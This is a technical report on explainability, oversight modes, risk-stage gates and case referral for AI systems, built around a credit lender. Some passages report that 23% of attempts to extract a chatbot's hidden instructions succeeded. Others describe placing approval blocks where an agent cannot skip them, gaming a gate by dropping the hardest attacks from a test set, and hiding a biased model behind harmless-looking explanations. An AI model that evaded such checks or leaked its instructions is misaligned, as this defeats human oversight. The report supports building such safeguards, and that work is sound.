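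The pipeline was tested on 10,000 rows of synthetic network traffic, where a model had to tell attacks from normal use, and the run's files were compared with those of an ordinary MLOps log. The pipeline produced every required file and the ordinary log did not, which is unsurprising, since the pipeline was built to do so. The test supports the claim that such a pipeline can be built from common tools. No auditors or reviewers took part, so it provides no evidence that a reviewer would notice a bad explanation.

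The pipeline in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It stores SHAP and LIME files with each version of a model that predicts heart disease. It blocks a release if the rate of positive predictions, or either of two accuracy measures, differs by more than 0.05 between men and women, but it has no comparable limit for explanations. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned quality gate that scores how faithful and robust SHAP and LIME explanations are. This gate could catch an explanation that misdescribes the model, but it could not detect that a model has learned something wrong if the explanation describes the model accurately.

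### One refused loan application

Suppose the lender's model estimates that a self-employed applicant has a 31% risk of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, and the average estimate is 12%. SHAP divides the 19 points between 12% and 31% among the inputs, and the credit officer sees something like this:

| Input | Applicant's value | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of employment | Self-employed | +9 points |
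| Existing debt | €14,000 | +7 points |
| Time at current address | 5 months | +6 points |
| Postcode | Outer district | +4 points |
| Savings | €9,000 | −7 points |

The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides revenue among players who earned it together. A smaller model with two inputs is enough to show how it works. Suppose its average estimate is 12% with neither input fixed, 18% with only self-employment fixed, 17% with only the debt fixed, and 28% with both. Self-employment adds 6 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes after the debt, so its Shapley value is the average, 8.5. The debt gets 7.5 by the same reasoning, and together they account for the 16 points between 12% and 28%. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

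$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *f(S)* is the average output with only the inputs in *S* fixed. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With many inputs, this takes too long to compute directly, so theommonly used KernelSHAP method estimates it. As *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes, KernelSHAP replaces each "absent" input with values from a background dataset, such as other people's applications.

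LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients show how the estimate changes for applications close to this one, whereas SHAP values show why this estimate differs from the average.

The officer can use the table to decide what to check first. If the credit register shows that the applicant repaid the €14,000 loan in May, the model has used a wrong figure, and the officer has to correct it and run the model again. Subtracting 7 points from the old estimate would leave 24%, which still means refusal, but the officer should not rely on that result. SHAP calculated the 7 points by comparing the €14,000 with other applicants' debts, not with zero debt, and averaging its effect over many combinations of inputs. If the model's new estimate is 19%, the officer can override the refusal.

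The officer cannot tell from the table whether this applicant would repay, whether self-employed people really default more often than the lender's other customers, or whether the lender should consider postcodes at all. An applicant who wants to know what to change to get the loan needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the inputs that would alter the result.

Goncalves and Correia name the override record but do not list its contents. For this case, it might read:

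```
case:            application 48213, model version 14
model's output:  refuse, 31% risk of default
verdict:         approve
reason:          loan of €14,000 repaid in May, register attached
input concerned: existing debt
rerun result:    19%
reviewer, time:  credit officer 7, 12 March, 10:42
```

The most useful addition to each record is a line naming the input concerned. If thirty records in a month list existing debt, the lender probably has a problem with its debt data.

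### Stability and parsimony

The credit specialist doing release review needs to look beyond a single application, so the software averages each input's SHAP values over a large sample, ignoring plus and minus signs, and ranks the inputs by the result. Suppose the averages for the new version are 6 points for employment, 5 for postcode, 4 for debt, 3 for savings and 2 for time at the current address.

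Goncalves and Correia run two checks on such a ranking. For stability, the software computes the explanations again with a small change, such as a different random sample of applications, and compares the two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *dᵢ* is the difference between an input's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. If postcode and debt swap places in the rerun and no other rank changes, the score is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

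Parsimony is the top few inputs' share of the total attribution. Here the top three have 15 of 20 points, or 75%. If the top three of 200 inputs had only 10%, nobody could summarise the reasons for the model's output in a short report, and the specialist would need another way to examine the model.

A low score on either check is a good reason to hold a release. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that always relies heavily on postcode would have explanations that are both stable and parsimonious. Spearman's correlation also treats all ranks alike, so swapping the top two inputs lowers the score no more than swapping the bottom two, although the specialist cares far more about the top. Developers can also train a model to do well on similar measures. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds training penalties for attributions that are spread over many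 inputs or vary between similar cases. This may produce a better model, but a lender that used it should not count the resulting scores as independent support.

### Explanations that disagree or hide something

The stability check repeats one method, but different methods often disagree much more than repeated runs of the same one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a benchmark of six methods in which the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German credit data, reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagree even about whether a value pushes the output up or down.

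Explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two main causes, which are differences in how methods treat inputs that act in combination and how they treat inputs that are correlated. For example, if high earners tend to pay high rents, one method might fill in a missing rent with any applicant's rent, and another with a rent typical of the applicant's income. The resulting explanations could differ and both be correct.

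*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends several checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. Both methods should explain the same output with the same inputs, and should treat missing inputs and the baseline in the same way. The engineer should also compare each result with a longer, more exact computation. The disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. An engineer should complete them before the credit specialist sees the report.

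In the meantime, the specialist can rely partly on agreement between methods. *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one method, though it does not prove that the pattern is right. In tests reported in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME mostly identified the correct top features, but neither fully captured the direction of the change in output. An officer who needs to know whether a longer time at the same address would help an applicant should therefore change that input and rerun the model.

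Changing the model can also change the explanations without changing the decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models that made the same predictions could still have different SHAP attributions. If the lender switches to another type of model, a new feature ranking does not by itself mean that the model treats applicants differently.

The problem is more serious when an explanation hides the model's reliance on a feature that the lender does not want it to use. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using US income data. They grouped ages into ranges before computing the explanation, an ordinary step in data preparation. In one person's explanation, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model had not changed. An analyst could do this in good faith or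 to conceal discrimination. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* also cites earlier work showing that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations.

The specialist cannot see any of this in the ranking. Goncalves and Correia's pipeline stores a hash of the feature list with each explanation, so the lender could have the software flag any change in how it represents those features. The lender should also test, without using attributions, whether the model relies on age. It can shuffle the ages among past applications to see how much the estimates change, and it can compare error rates between age groups. The comparison by group matters even if the model has no age column, because other inputs, such as years of employment, may carry much of the same information.

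### Correcting a model that relies on the wrong feature

If the specialist decides that postcode should not be the second most important reason for refusals, there are three ways to correct the model. Each produces a new version that has to pass the release gate again.

Removing the feature is the simplest option, and it is the obvious choice when the law prohibits using the feature. The specialist can easily verify that the postcode is gone. But the model may recover the information from other inputs, such as the branch where the person applied. Removal may also be too crude if the feature is sometimes relevant, as a postcode might be for a loan secured on a house.

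The lender can instead change the training data so that the wrong feature no longer predicts the outcome. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) does this with photographs by copying an image, altering the parts that should not matter, and adding the copy to the training set with the same label. The lender could similarly add copies of past applications, changing the postcode but keeping the repayment result. This would assume that the postcode made no difference to repayment. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses attributions to guide changes to the training data. On German credit data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, retraining on the changed data reduced a measure of discrimination by up to 80%.

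The third way is to penalise the model during training for relying on the feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first two parts are:

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\ln p_{nk}\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Bigl(\sum_k\frac{\partial\ln p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^{2}$$

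The "answers" term is the usual loss, which grows when the model gives a low probability *p* to the outcome that occurred, for which *y* is 1. In the "reasons" term, the reviewer sets *Aₙd* to 1 if input *d* should not matter for application *n*, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that input. Where *Aₙd* is 1, a strong response in either direction increases the loss, so training pushes the model to rely on other inputs. The last term keeps the model's parameters *θ* small.

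The weight λ₁ determines how much the reviewer's verdicts count. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms of the loss function are of similar size. If it is far too high, training puts too little weight on right answers, and the model does no better than chance. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to removing the marked inputs outright because a reviewer's marks may be imprecise.

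They tested the method on a dataset that combined measurements of breast tumours with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers, which happened to predict the answer. An ordinary model was right 92% of the time, but only 81% once they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A model trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with or without the flower measurements. The reviewer doesn't have to mark every case. In a toy example with coloured images, 50 marked examples, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to change the rule the model learned, as long as every training batch included some.

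The penalty requires a model whose output has a derivative with respect to its inputs, such as a neural network. If the lender uses decision trees, it will have to remove the feature or change the data instead. *FairSHAP* used a tree-based model.

More recent results support changing the data rather than constraining the model's explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained models to recognise clothing in images that also contained a misleading clue, such as a coloured square that usually appeared with a particular kind of garment. They then tested the models on images where the clue was random. Penalties and similar constraints on attributions raised a score for how well the explanations matched the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, chiefly by showing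 the model the garment alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Changing the images worked less well when the clue was a colour cast over the whole image, which is more like a postcode whose information is spread over several other inputs.

These experiments used images, so the exact figures may not carry over to credit data, but the general lesson probably does. If postcode drops from second place to tenth in the explanation after a correction, the specialist knows only that the explanation changed, and must test separately whether the model did. A reasonable first test is to shuffle the postcodes among past applications. If the correction worked, the model's estimates should hardly change.

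The release gate can reject a corrected model. Dembinsky and colleagues found that models that relied less on the clue often did no better, or did worse, on test images that still contained it. The lender's past applications also contain its old patterns, so a corrected model might have a 6.3% error rate on them and fail the 6% limit, while the flawed model passes. The lender should therefore require in advance that corrected versions also pass a test in which the postcode is uninformative, and specify how much accuracy on past applications it will give up.

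### Explanations and over-reliance

Explanations are also supposed to help the credit officers doing output review follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Several experiments suggest that explanations mostly lead people to follow the model.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people relied on AI advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw the advice alone, and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations in ordinary language. The score rose because participants agreed with the AI more often in general, and the AI was right more often than it was wrong. They did not become noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. On this measure, an officer at the lender who approved all 2,000 outputs a day without reading them would score 95% and catch none of the 100 errors.

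*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people from tabular data about income, a task fairly close to credit scoring. They did best when the AI's advice came with similar past cases, less well with no AI, and worst when the advice came with highlighted features, a form of feature attribution. In a second task, which used text, they did better with highlighted features than with no AI, but similar cases again worked best. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance on it, but written explanations did not.

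In *CoAX* (2026), however, participants who saw attributions gave the correct label more often than those who saw no explanation, and they kept some of this advantage after the attributions were removed. But they learned the correct answers as they went along, whereas a credit officer may wait a year to find out whether approving a loan was the right decision.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, offer the best reply to the negative results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and that many explanations have failed because they did not make checking easier. Their five studies, with 731 participants, support this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people over-relied on the AI less often when the explanation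 was simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned them more money. *When Do XAI Methods Work* (2022), by the same team, found that explanations reduced over-reliance on hard tasks, where checking unaided took a lot of effort, but not on easy ones.

De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) found that explanations helped people who were looking for the shortest path through a network or correcting spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions the most, and partial explanations still did better than none. In both tasks, a person can largely tell from the explanation whether the suggestion is right.

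Loan applications are harder. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that feature-based explanations of real decisions rarely let anyone confirm that a recommendation is correct. For example, if an explanation lists "Self-employed, +9 points", nothing in the applicant's file could show that 9 is the right number. This may explain why attributions do so poorly in some experiments, and it suggests that the lender should give the officer something to check for each one. The line about existing debt could link to the entry in the credit register, and the line about income could show the tax return next to the figure the model used. An officer could then find the repaid loan in seconds. These checks would catch wrong inputs, but not wrong conclusions drawn from correct inputs.

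For those errors, the lender could show the officer reasons why the model might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the usual explanations supporting the model's output. For the self-employed applicant, the lender might tell the officer that the model was trained on only a few hundred self-employed people. The lender could also show similar past cases, which worked well in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. But if it has refused most self-employed applicants, it has few repayment results for them, so the officer will see few cases that could show the refusals were mistaken.

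## Review at the risk stage

A lender's risk owner may accept the remaining risks of a system in January, and a change that nobody regards as a new version may make them worse in March. The risk stage therefore needs a way to bring the reviewer back. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that does this for generative AI. It has 43 criteria, written as policy-as-code, and stores every result with the article of the AI Act that it relates to. The criteria belong to six modules:

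| Module | Criteria | Articles | When it runs | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before deployment | Where the system's data came from |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Before deployment | Whether a change calls for a new risk assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | At the release gate | How often attacks on the system succeed |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | At the release gate | Whether answers vary with the user's apparent age, income, region or gender |
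| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | In use | Which actions a person approves or reviews |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | In use | Whether the records are complete and show tampering |

The checks before release add about 45 minutes to a pipeline run, including 32 minutes for robustness tests. The risk registry and the oversight hooks matter most to reviewers. The registry determines when a person must reassess a changed system (release review), and the hooks determine which of the system's actions a person sees (output review).

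### Drift signals and graded responses

The registry reopens a risk assessment when it detects any of five signals. Paul and Nandy chose these signals for language models, but most have a rough counterpart at the lender.

| Signal | In Paul and Nandy's design | Possible counterpart at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in outputs | Answers over a rolling 24 hours differ from earlier ones | The average default estimate rises from 12% to 15% |
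| Change in reference documents | The documents the system looks up no longer match the stored hash | A new supplier of credit register data |
| Change in the prompt template | Someone edits the system's standing instructions | A new cut-off for refusals |
| Change in an adapter | Someone alters a small trained add-on to the model | Monthly retraining |
| New capability | Monthly tests show that the system can do something new | Hardly applies to a scoring model |

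To measure a shift in outputs, the software turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

The response has three levels. At the first, software repeats the robustness tests within 4 hours. At the second, a person also reviews the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, within 48 hours. The third is a full conformity reassessment. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, a plan for the British government's use of AI, similarly combines five triggers for model updates with a tiered response.

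Paul and Nandy assign new capabilities to the third level but do not assign the other four signals, so the lender has to assign those itself. For each one, it could ask whether a test can determine if the change is acceptable. Monthly retraining within the planned limits can probably go to the automatic tests, because the lender already knows which results it would accept. A new cut-off should go to a person even if every test passes, because it changes who gets a loan and no test can determine whether that is acceptable.

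If the signals are too sensitive, reviewers will stop responding to them. In one of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, Leest and colleagues show that poorly calibrated monitors can raise many alarms with little guidance on what they mean, and that some teams then ignore or disable the monitors. In another, Lewis and colleagues suggest a way to calibrate them. Their Augur software introduces artificial drift before release and compares various drift measures with the resulting change in performance. The lender could do this by making the applicants in a test set gradually poorer.

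The registry can also miss a change to an input that nobody declared. Suppose an undeclared script converts foreign incomes into euros. An edit to the script would alter the model's estimates without changing any stored hash, and only the signal for shifted outputs might catch it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) studies a closely related problem by replaying 714 public pipelines. It examines when evidence about an old version can support a new one, and how often developers fail to declare all the inputs on which that depends.

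### How index rebuilds made a chatbot less accurate

Paul and Nandy tested the design on a chatbot for regulated advice, which they classify as high-risk under the same heading as credit scoring. For each question, the chatbot looks up passages in an index of 84,000 documents, and a language model uses them to write the answer. They rebuilt the index weekly without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the hallucination rate (the share of answers with made-up content) on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%.

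The number of bad answers rose from 16 to about 36. If users' questions resembled the test questions, the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers would have included about 380 hallucinations before the rebuilds and 850 after them. Paul and Nandy argue that a rebuild like this falls outside the Act's rules on substantial modification because the model's weights stay the same, although the legal definition does not mention weights.

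The registry detected the first rebuild because the documents no longer matched the hash from the last assessment. But a hash shows only that something changed, and correcting a typing error would also have changed it. The software would have to ask the 500 questions again to find out whether the answers had got worse. The first level of response might not include this, because it repeats the robustness tests, which are mostly attacks such as instructions hidden in a document. A chatbot could resist every attack and still quote the wrong interest rate. Each signal should therefore trigger a test of whatever that change could damage.

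The lender also has to decide what to compare the new result with. The three rebuilds added 3.9 points in total, an average of 1.3 each. If the increases were about equal, all three versions would have stayed within a limit of 2 points above the previous version's rate, but the second would have exceeded a limit of 2 points above the rate at the last full assessment.

Another decision is which version should run during the review. At the 7.1% rate, about 1,700 of the 24,000 answers the chatbot gives in 48 hours would contain hallucinations. Testing the new index while the old one still serves users would be safer. *RAGWarrant* (2026) describes a gate for changes to how a system looks up documents. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require several documents, one change reduced costs but lowered answer quality by more than the margin declared in advance, so the gate withheld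 it. According to the paper, a strict gate can also delay a useful change.

### Waiting for approval, queueing and sampling

The oversight hooks assign each of the system's actions to one of three modes, depending on how critical it is and how autonomously the system acts:

- **Synchronous:** the system waits until a person approves. This mode is for irreversible actions.
- **Asynchronous:** the system acts at once, and a person reviews the action within a set time. This is for reversible actions with moderate risk.
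- **Statistical:** the system acts alone, and people review a sample.

The lender should wait for approval before paying out a loan, because the money may be hard to recover. The system could raise a customer's credit limit at once and queue the decision for an officer to check the next morning. Reviewing a sample of payment reminders is probably enough.

Refusals are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The lender can reverse one the next day, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy. An action should count as reversible only if the person affected ends up no worse off after the reversal. Holding refusal letters until six o'clock helps because a refusal is still easy to reverse before the applicant receives it.

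These modes matter even more for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using other software. Paul and Nandy give the example of an agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. No reviewer can follow that, but the agent could work at full speed until it reaches an irreversible step and then wait. For example, a lending agent could collect the documents, calculate what the applicant can afford and draft the contract in seconds, then stop before the payment. The block should be in the payment system, where the agent cannot skip it.

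A series of reversible actions may add up to something irreversible. If an agent raises 4,000 credit limits overnight, some customers will have spent the money before an officer looks at the queue. A cap on the total increase per night would limit the damage without anyone approving each step. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) supports this approach with tests of agents that use software tools, in which constraints and budgets improved safety the most. Approval steps further protected high-risk operations, but they made the agents less successful at their tasks and added work for operators, so the paper recommends keeping them targeted. It simulated the approvals, so its results do not show how well real people would have judged the requests.

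The module's seven criteria also cover whether the modes work in practice. One compares the review queue with the reviewers' capacity. If 400 actions a day enter the lender's queue and the officers can review only 250, the backlog reaches 300 cases by the end of the second day. That is more than a day's work, so the lender can no longer meet a 24-hour deadline. Another criterion calculates the sample size needed for statistical review, and it flagged the chatbot team's 50 checks per 12,000 answers as far too few.

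### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, but a gate needs a number. Paul and Nandy calculate the lowest acceptable pass rate from three declared inputs:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}}=\max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}}-\delta)$$

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop from that level the company will tolerate. The floor is the minimum for this kind of system, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The pipeline records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

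Paul and Nandy use the formula for robustness, but it works equally well for accuracy. Suppose the accuracy stated in the lender's documentation is 95%, the lender tolerates a loss of 1 percentage point, and the floor is 93%. The threshold is the larger of 93% and 94%, so the new version must be right at least 94% of the time, which matches the 6% error limit in the lender's gate rule. A version with a 6.4% error rate is right 93.6% of the time and fails, even though it clears the floor. If the lender tolerated a loss of 3 points, the subtraction would give 92%, and the floor would apply instead.

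The formula rewards modest claims. If the documentation had claimed only 94%, the threshold would have been 93% and the same version would have passed. Someone other than the developers should therefore check the baseline. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), which is about software that proposes changes to AI agents, recommends separating three roles. One party builds the software that proposes the changes, another sets the margins and risk limits, and an independent reviewer approves or halts them. The paper did not test this arrangement, but the conflict of interest it addresses is plain enough. At the lender, it might look like this:

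| Input | Who proposes it | Who signs it | What the signer needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 95% | Developers | A validator outside the development team | The result of repeating the test |
| Tolerated loss: 1 point | Credit specialist | Risk owner | The effect on applicants: 20 more wrong outputs a day |
| Floor: 93% | Risk owner | Management board | The benchmark or standard, or the reasons for choosing a number without one |

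All three should sign before anyone sees the new version's results. The compliance officer who signs at the release gate sets none of the inputs.

These signatures are still internal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The report covers general-purpose AI, but a credit lender is in a similar position because it carries out its own conformity assessment.

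For some legal standards, someone must choose what to measure before setting a limit. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases", which is hard to apply to a chatbot's free text. Paul and Nandy keep a question the same, vary only what it implies about the user, and compare eight features of the answers, such as how strongly the chatbot recommends something. The system passes if no feature differs by a statistically significant amount between groups. The number of test questions affects the result, because a biased chatbot may pass a test of 20 questions and a chatbot with only trivial differences may fail a test of 20,000. Someone should therefore also declare the number of questions and the smallest difference that matters.

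### What the evaluation found

Paul and Nandy compared their pipeline with a manual audit of two systems, the chatbot and a marketing text generator. The pipeline reproduced all eight of the audit's findings about the chatbot and all four about the generator. One finding was that the chatbot had never been tested against attacks. When the pipeline ran 200 attacks, 23% of the attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions succeeded, as did 8% of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice.

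The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software flagged, or almost two hours per finding, so a company that planned for the software to replace its reviewers would be short of staff. Paul and Nandy do not report how long it took to write the 43 criteria and adapt them to the two systems.

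The agreement on eight out of eight does not show that the pipeline catches every problem, because a problem missed by both the pipeline and the manual audit would not lower the score. The paper does not report whether the auditors knew the software's results while they worked, or how many of the software's warnings were false. The conference's abstract of *Governance-as-Code* presents the 12 findings as failures that existing documentation tools had missed, and does not compare them with those of a manual audit. In the paper, Paul and Nandy explain that they changed the comparison after reviewers pointed out that such tools were never meant to enforce compliance.

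The count also includes some findings that are not breaches of the articles they cite. Paul and Nandy classify the marketing generator as a limited-risk system, but three of its four findings cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. Fixing those problems may still be good practice. The evaluation shows that the checks can run on real systems and find problems that experts also consider important. It cannot show how many problems the checks miss, and two systems are too few to predict how the pipeline would perform on others.

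### Gates that tighten with risk

Applying all 43 criteria to every system would waste reviewers' time on harmless systems. Nirujan and colleagues describe two gates that are strict in different ways.

The gate by Butt and colleagues (2026) evaluates rules at data preparation, training, validation, release and operation. A model advances only if the evidence satisfies the rules that apply to it, and a missing result counts as a failure. If the lender's fairness test crashed overnight, for example, this gate would block the release. Eraganeni's gate (2026) requires more evidence for higher-risk models, which need a fairness evaluation, explainability checks and a person's approval, while lower-risk models can go through a less demanding process.

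A lender could combine the two by using the risk level to decide which evidence a release needs and blocking any release that lacks it. The credit-scoring model would need a reviewer's approval, while a tool that sorts internal mail would need only the automatic tests. If those tests failed to run, the mail tool's release would still be blocked.

The gate in *Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) adds a useful safeguard by setting separate minimum scores for traceability and explainability at each risk level, so a model with excellent records but poor explanations cannot pass on its average. The gate can pass a system, issue a warning or block it, and its policy can name blockers, such as a leak of personal data, that stop the release whatever the scores are. Muhammad and colleagues evaluated the gate on synthetic cases and some real models, and describe it as a proof of concept.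 Neither their evaluation nor the review's account of the other two gates shows that stricter gates reduced harm.

### How the risk stage fails

All these gates depend on someone having classified the system correctly. Paul and Nandy assume the legal classification is settled before their pipeline runs. In Eraganeni's design, a wrong risk level would remove the approval step where a person might have noticed the mistake.

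Suppose the lender's marketing team builds a tool that estimates customers' incomes to decide who gets a brochure, and registers it as low-risk. A year later, the credit department starts using the estimates to set credit limits. None of the five drift signals measures a change in use, and the tool itself has not changed. The lender can reduce this danger by having someone outside the team classify each system and by requiring a new classification before another department gets access to its outputs.

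Loosened thresholds are easier to detect, because Muhammad and colleagues' design keeps the thresholds in a versioned file, where a reviewer can see the old and new values side by side. Raising the tolerated loss from 1 point to 2, for example, would lower the threshold to 93% and let through the version with a 6.4% error rate. There may be a good reason for the change, but the developers who need the release should not be able to make it alone. The lender could require the risk owner to sign any change, and could apply it only from the next release.

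A team can get the same result without changing the threshold by making the test easier. If it removes the 50 most effective attacks from a set of 200, the pass rate will probably rise even though the system is no safer. Changes to test sets should therefore require the same signature as changes to thresholds.

Risks missing from the register are the hardest failure to catch, because the software has no entry to check. One line of the lender's gate rule requires that no high risk is still open, and an empty register would satisfy it. The chatbot's register listed 14 risks, but none concerned the chatbot's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it had acquired when the team trained it further. An automated check can compare the register with a list of known capabilities, but someone has to think of a capability or see it in use before it can be listed.

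The person who reviews the risk matrix should therefore also look for risks it doesn't list. Complaints and the reasons officers give for overrides are good places to start, since they come from people who have seen the system fail. In another study that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, Cabrera and colleagues used failure reports from end users to help developers find errors they had missed. If several self-employed applicants complain that the lender ignored their tax returns, the reviewer may have found a risk that belongs in the register, even though every automated check has passed.

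## Choosing which cases and how many to review

Once a lender has chosen an oversight mode, which settles whether a credit officer acts before or after the model, it must still decide which of the day's 2,000 applications the officer should read. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 officers. The lender can refer suspicious cases to its officers to catch errors, and it can sample cases at random to estimate the error rate. It needs to do both, because it can learn little about the other cases from the suspicious ones and would catch few errors with a small random sample.

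### When a case is worth a reviewer's time

A review is worth its cost if it prevents more loss than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong output, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *r* the cost of the review. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, so let *w* be the chance that they override a correct output and *k* the cost of doing so. The lender should refer the case if

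$$p\,c\,L > r+(1-p)\,w\,k \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{r+wk}{cL+wk}$$

Suppose a wrong output costs €2,000 and a review costs €15. Officers catch 60% of wrong outputs but also override 5% of correct ones, and each of these mistaken overrides costs €200. The threshold for review is then an error probability of 25/1,210, or about 2.1%.

The average application has a 5% chance of error, so a lender that cannot tell risky cases from safe ones should, on these figures, review all 2,000. The officers would correct 60 errors a day and introduce 95 new ones. Review is still worthwhile, but only because a wrong override costs a tenth as much as a wrong output. If half the applications had a 1% chance of error and the other half 9%, the lender could skip the safer half, which would save 167 hours of review a day and leave ten errors unreviewed.

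The threshold is sensitive to figures that the lender may know only roughly:

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Officers catch 30% of errors | 4.1% |
| A wrong output costs €500 | 8.1% |
| A wrong override costs €2,000 | 8.8% |

The last row is quite realistic, since an officer who overrides a correct refusal may be lending to someone who will default. The lender should therefore calculate separate thresholds for refusals and approvals. It should also count the applicant's loss, not only its own. Wrongly refusing an applicant may cost the lender only some interest, but human oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect the applicant's rights.

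### Estimating the chance of error

The rule needs an estimate of *p* for each application. "Learning to defer" methods train software to decide when a model should hand a case to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the model and the referral rule together. Later methods leave the model unchanged and learn only when to refer. These suit the lender better, because it can improve the referral rule without retraining a model that has already passed the release gate.

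Such software learns from records of past cases that include the model's output, the reviewer's verdict and the right answer. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that these records are complete and that conditions stay the same after release. For example, a lender whose officers have reviewed only refusals has no verdicts on approvals for the software to learn from.

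The referral rule also affects what the software can learn later. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it refers the case. If a few early reviews wrongly make one type of case look safe, the system stops referring that type and gets no further reviews that could correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. The lender could get a similar safeguard by also reviewing a random sample of the cases that the rule does not refer.

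### Why a model's confidence can mislead

The model's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for a separate estimate, because it doesn't account for errors in the input data. For example, a credit model with a cut-off of 20% might refer only close calls, such as default estimates between 15% and 25%. Reviewers would then miss the self-employed applicant with the repaid €14,000 loan, whose estimate of 31% was based on an out-of-date debt figure.

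Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, compared two ways of choosing entries for review on an accounting platform where bookkeepers confirm or correct a model's entries. They trained a second model on logged data to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm each entry. When staff could review 20% of entries, choosing them by the original model's confidence left 36.3% of the necessary corrections unreviewed, compared with 29.1% using the second model's predictions. About a quarter of the entries needed correcting, so even a perfect ranking would have missed about 23% of the corrections.

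The additional logged data probably accounts for most of the improvement. Sinha and Pandey attribute it to calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the model is right), but recalibrating the original confidence score barely improved its ranking of cases. The lender's error estimate should therefore use information that the credit model lacks, such as the age of each register entry.

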